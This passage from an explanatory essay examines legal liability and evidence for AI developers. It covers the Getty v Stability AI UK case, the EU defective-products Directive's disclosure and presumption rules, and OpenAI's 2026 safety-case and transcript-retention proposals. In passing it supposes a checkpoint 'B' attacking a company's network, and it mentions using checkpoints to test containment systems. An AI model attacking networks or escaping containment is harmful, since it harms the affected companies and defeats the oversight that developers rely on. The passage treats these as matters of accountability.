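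Getty had also alleged that some of the copying during training took place in the United Kingdom. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty struggled to work out what had happened where, and that Stability's limited record-keeping made this harder. Getty also failed to follow up its questions about Stability's documents properly, so it could not ask for adverse inferences from the gaps. Stability's witnesses then gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training had used servers outside the country, and Getty dropped the claim before the court could decide it.

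A claimant who can't reconstruct a training run has to put much of its effort into establishing facts that the developer could have recorded automatically. This doesn't show that poor records won the case for Stability, because the witnesses may have been right.

A claim that fails for lack of proof has not necessarily been disproved. In a later ruling, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith insisted that the court's order state that Getty had abandoned certain claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. Likewise, a finding that nobody proved B's ability in March shouldn't be cited a year later as a finding that B lacked it. Smith also allowed Getty to appeal against her rejection of its remaining copyright claim, and according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty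 was to ask the Court of Appeal to find that Stability had infringed its copyright.

### Defective products in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) divides the burden of proof more explicitly. It lets people claim compensation from manufacturers for damage caused by defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to Mondaq.

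The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that someone with a plausible claim can ask the court for access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. The court can order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, and it has to protect confidential information.

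Under the Directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if its manufacturer refuses to disclose the evidence, and the manufacturer then has to disprove the defect. Chambers and Partners lists two other situations that lead to the same presumption: the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. In England, by contrast, Smith could choose whether to hold a missing witness against Stability.

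The Directive also helps claimants who face excessive difficulty proving a defect because a product is technically complex. If they show that a defect was likely, the court presumes that there was one. This could matter in a dispute over an AI model, where the claimant may have every document and still be unable to explain why the model acted as it did.

Manufacturers have a defence against liability if they prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is an objective test of whether the problem was *discoverable*, in the sense used earlier, so a developer can't rely on not having *known* about it. A published elicitation method that the developer never tried could therefore defeat the defence.

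The relevant period can extend beyond the release date, because the Directive also counts knowledge available while the manufacturer still controlled the product. A company that runs C on its own servers and keeps updating it may therefore have to keep up with new methods. A company may not have to do so if it published C's weights and can no longer change the copies.

The Directive often wouldn't cover a checkpoint like B. It compensates individuals for particular kinds of damage, so a company whose network B had attacked would need another legal basis for a claim, such as negligence or a contract. A hazardous ability isn't automatically a defect, since many useful products can do harm. Lawyers could also dispute whether use by the developer's own staff amounts to putting B into service.

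Its biggest weakness here is that a manufacturer has to disclose only the evidence it has. A developer that deleted B before anyone complained may have little to disclose, and being unable to produce B is not the same as refusing to. The claimant could still invoke the presumption for complex products, but would first have to show that a defect was likely.

Under the Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer, so a customer who fine-tunes C and sells the result may be liable if it causes damage. The customer would want to show that the dangerous behavior was already in C, while C's developer would want to show that the customer's training created it. Each holds the records of its own training, so a court would need both sets.

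### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's proposals of 29 September 2026 extend the idea of a safety case to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The proposals cover only training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

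By 18 November, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes them as new, along with a demand for stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. For a model like checkpoint B, somebody would have to justify giving it to staff before they received it.

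These rules require OpenAI's developers to produce evidence, but the people they have to persuade are also at OpenAI. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The post describes a judgement about whether the combined protections are sufficient, which leaves outsiders unsure how much doubt the reviewers would accept. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal instead has outside experts judge the argument and requires development to stop if they reject it.

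The September guidelines may do more for later investigations through their advice on records. OpenAI recommends that developers store their agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, for instance in write-once storage. It also recommends that developers use checkpoints from current training runs to attack their own containment systems, after a safety analysis. These exercises would leave dated evidence of what particular checkpoints could do. If a developer has committed to keeping transcripts permanently, an investigator who finds that B's are missing has a much better reason to draw an adverse inference.
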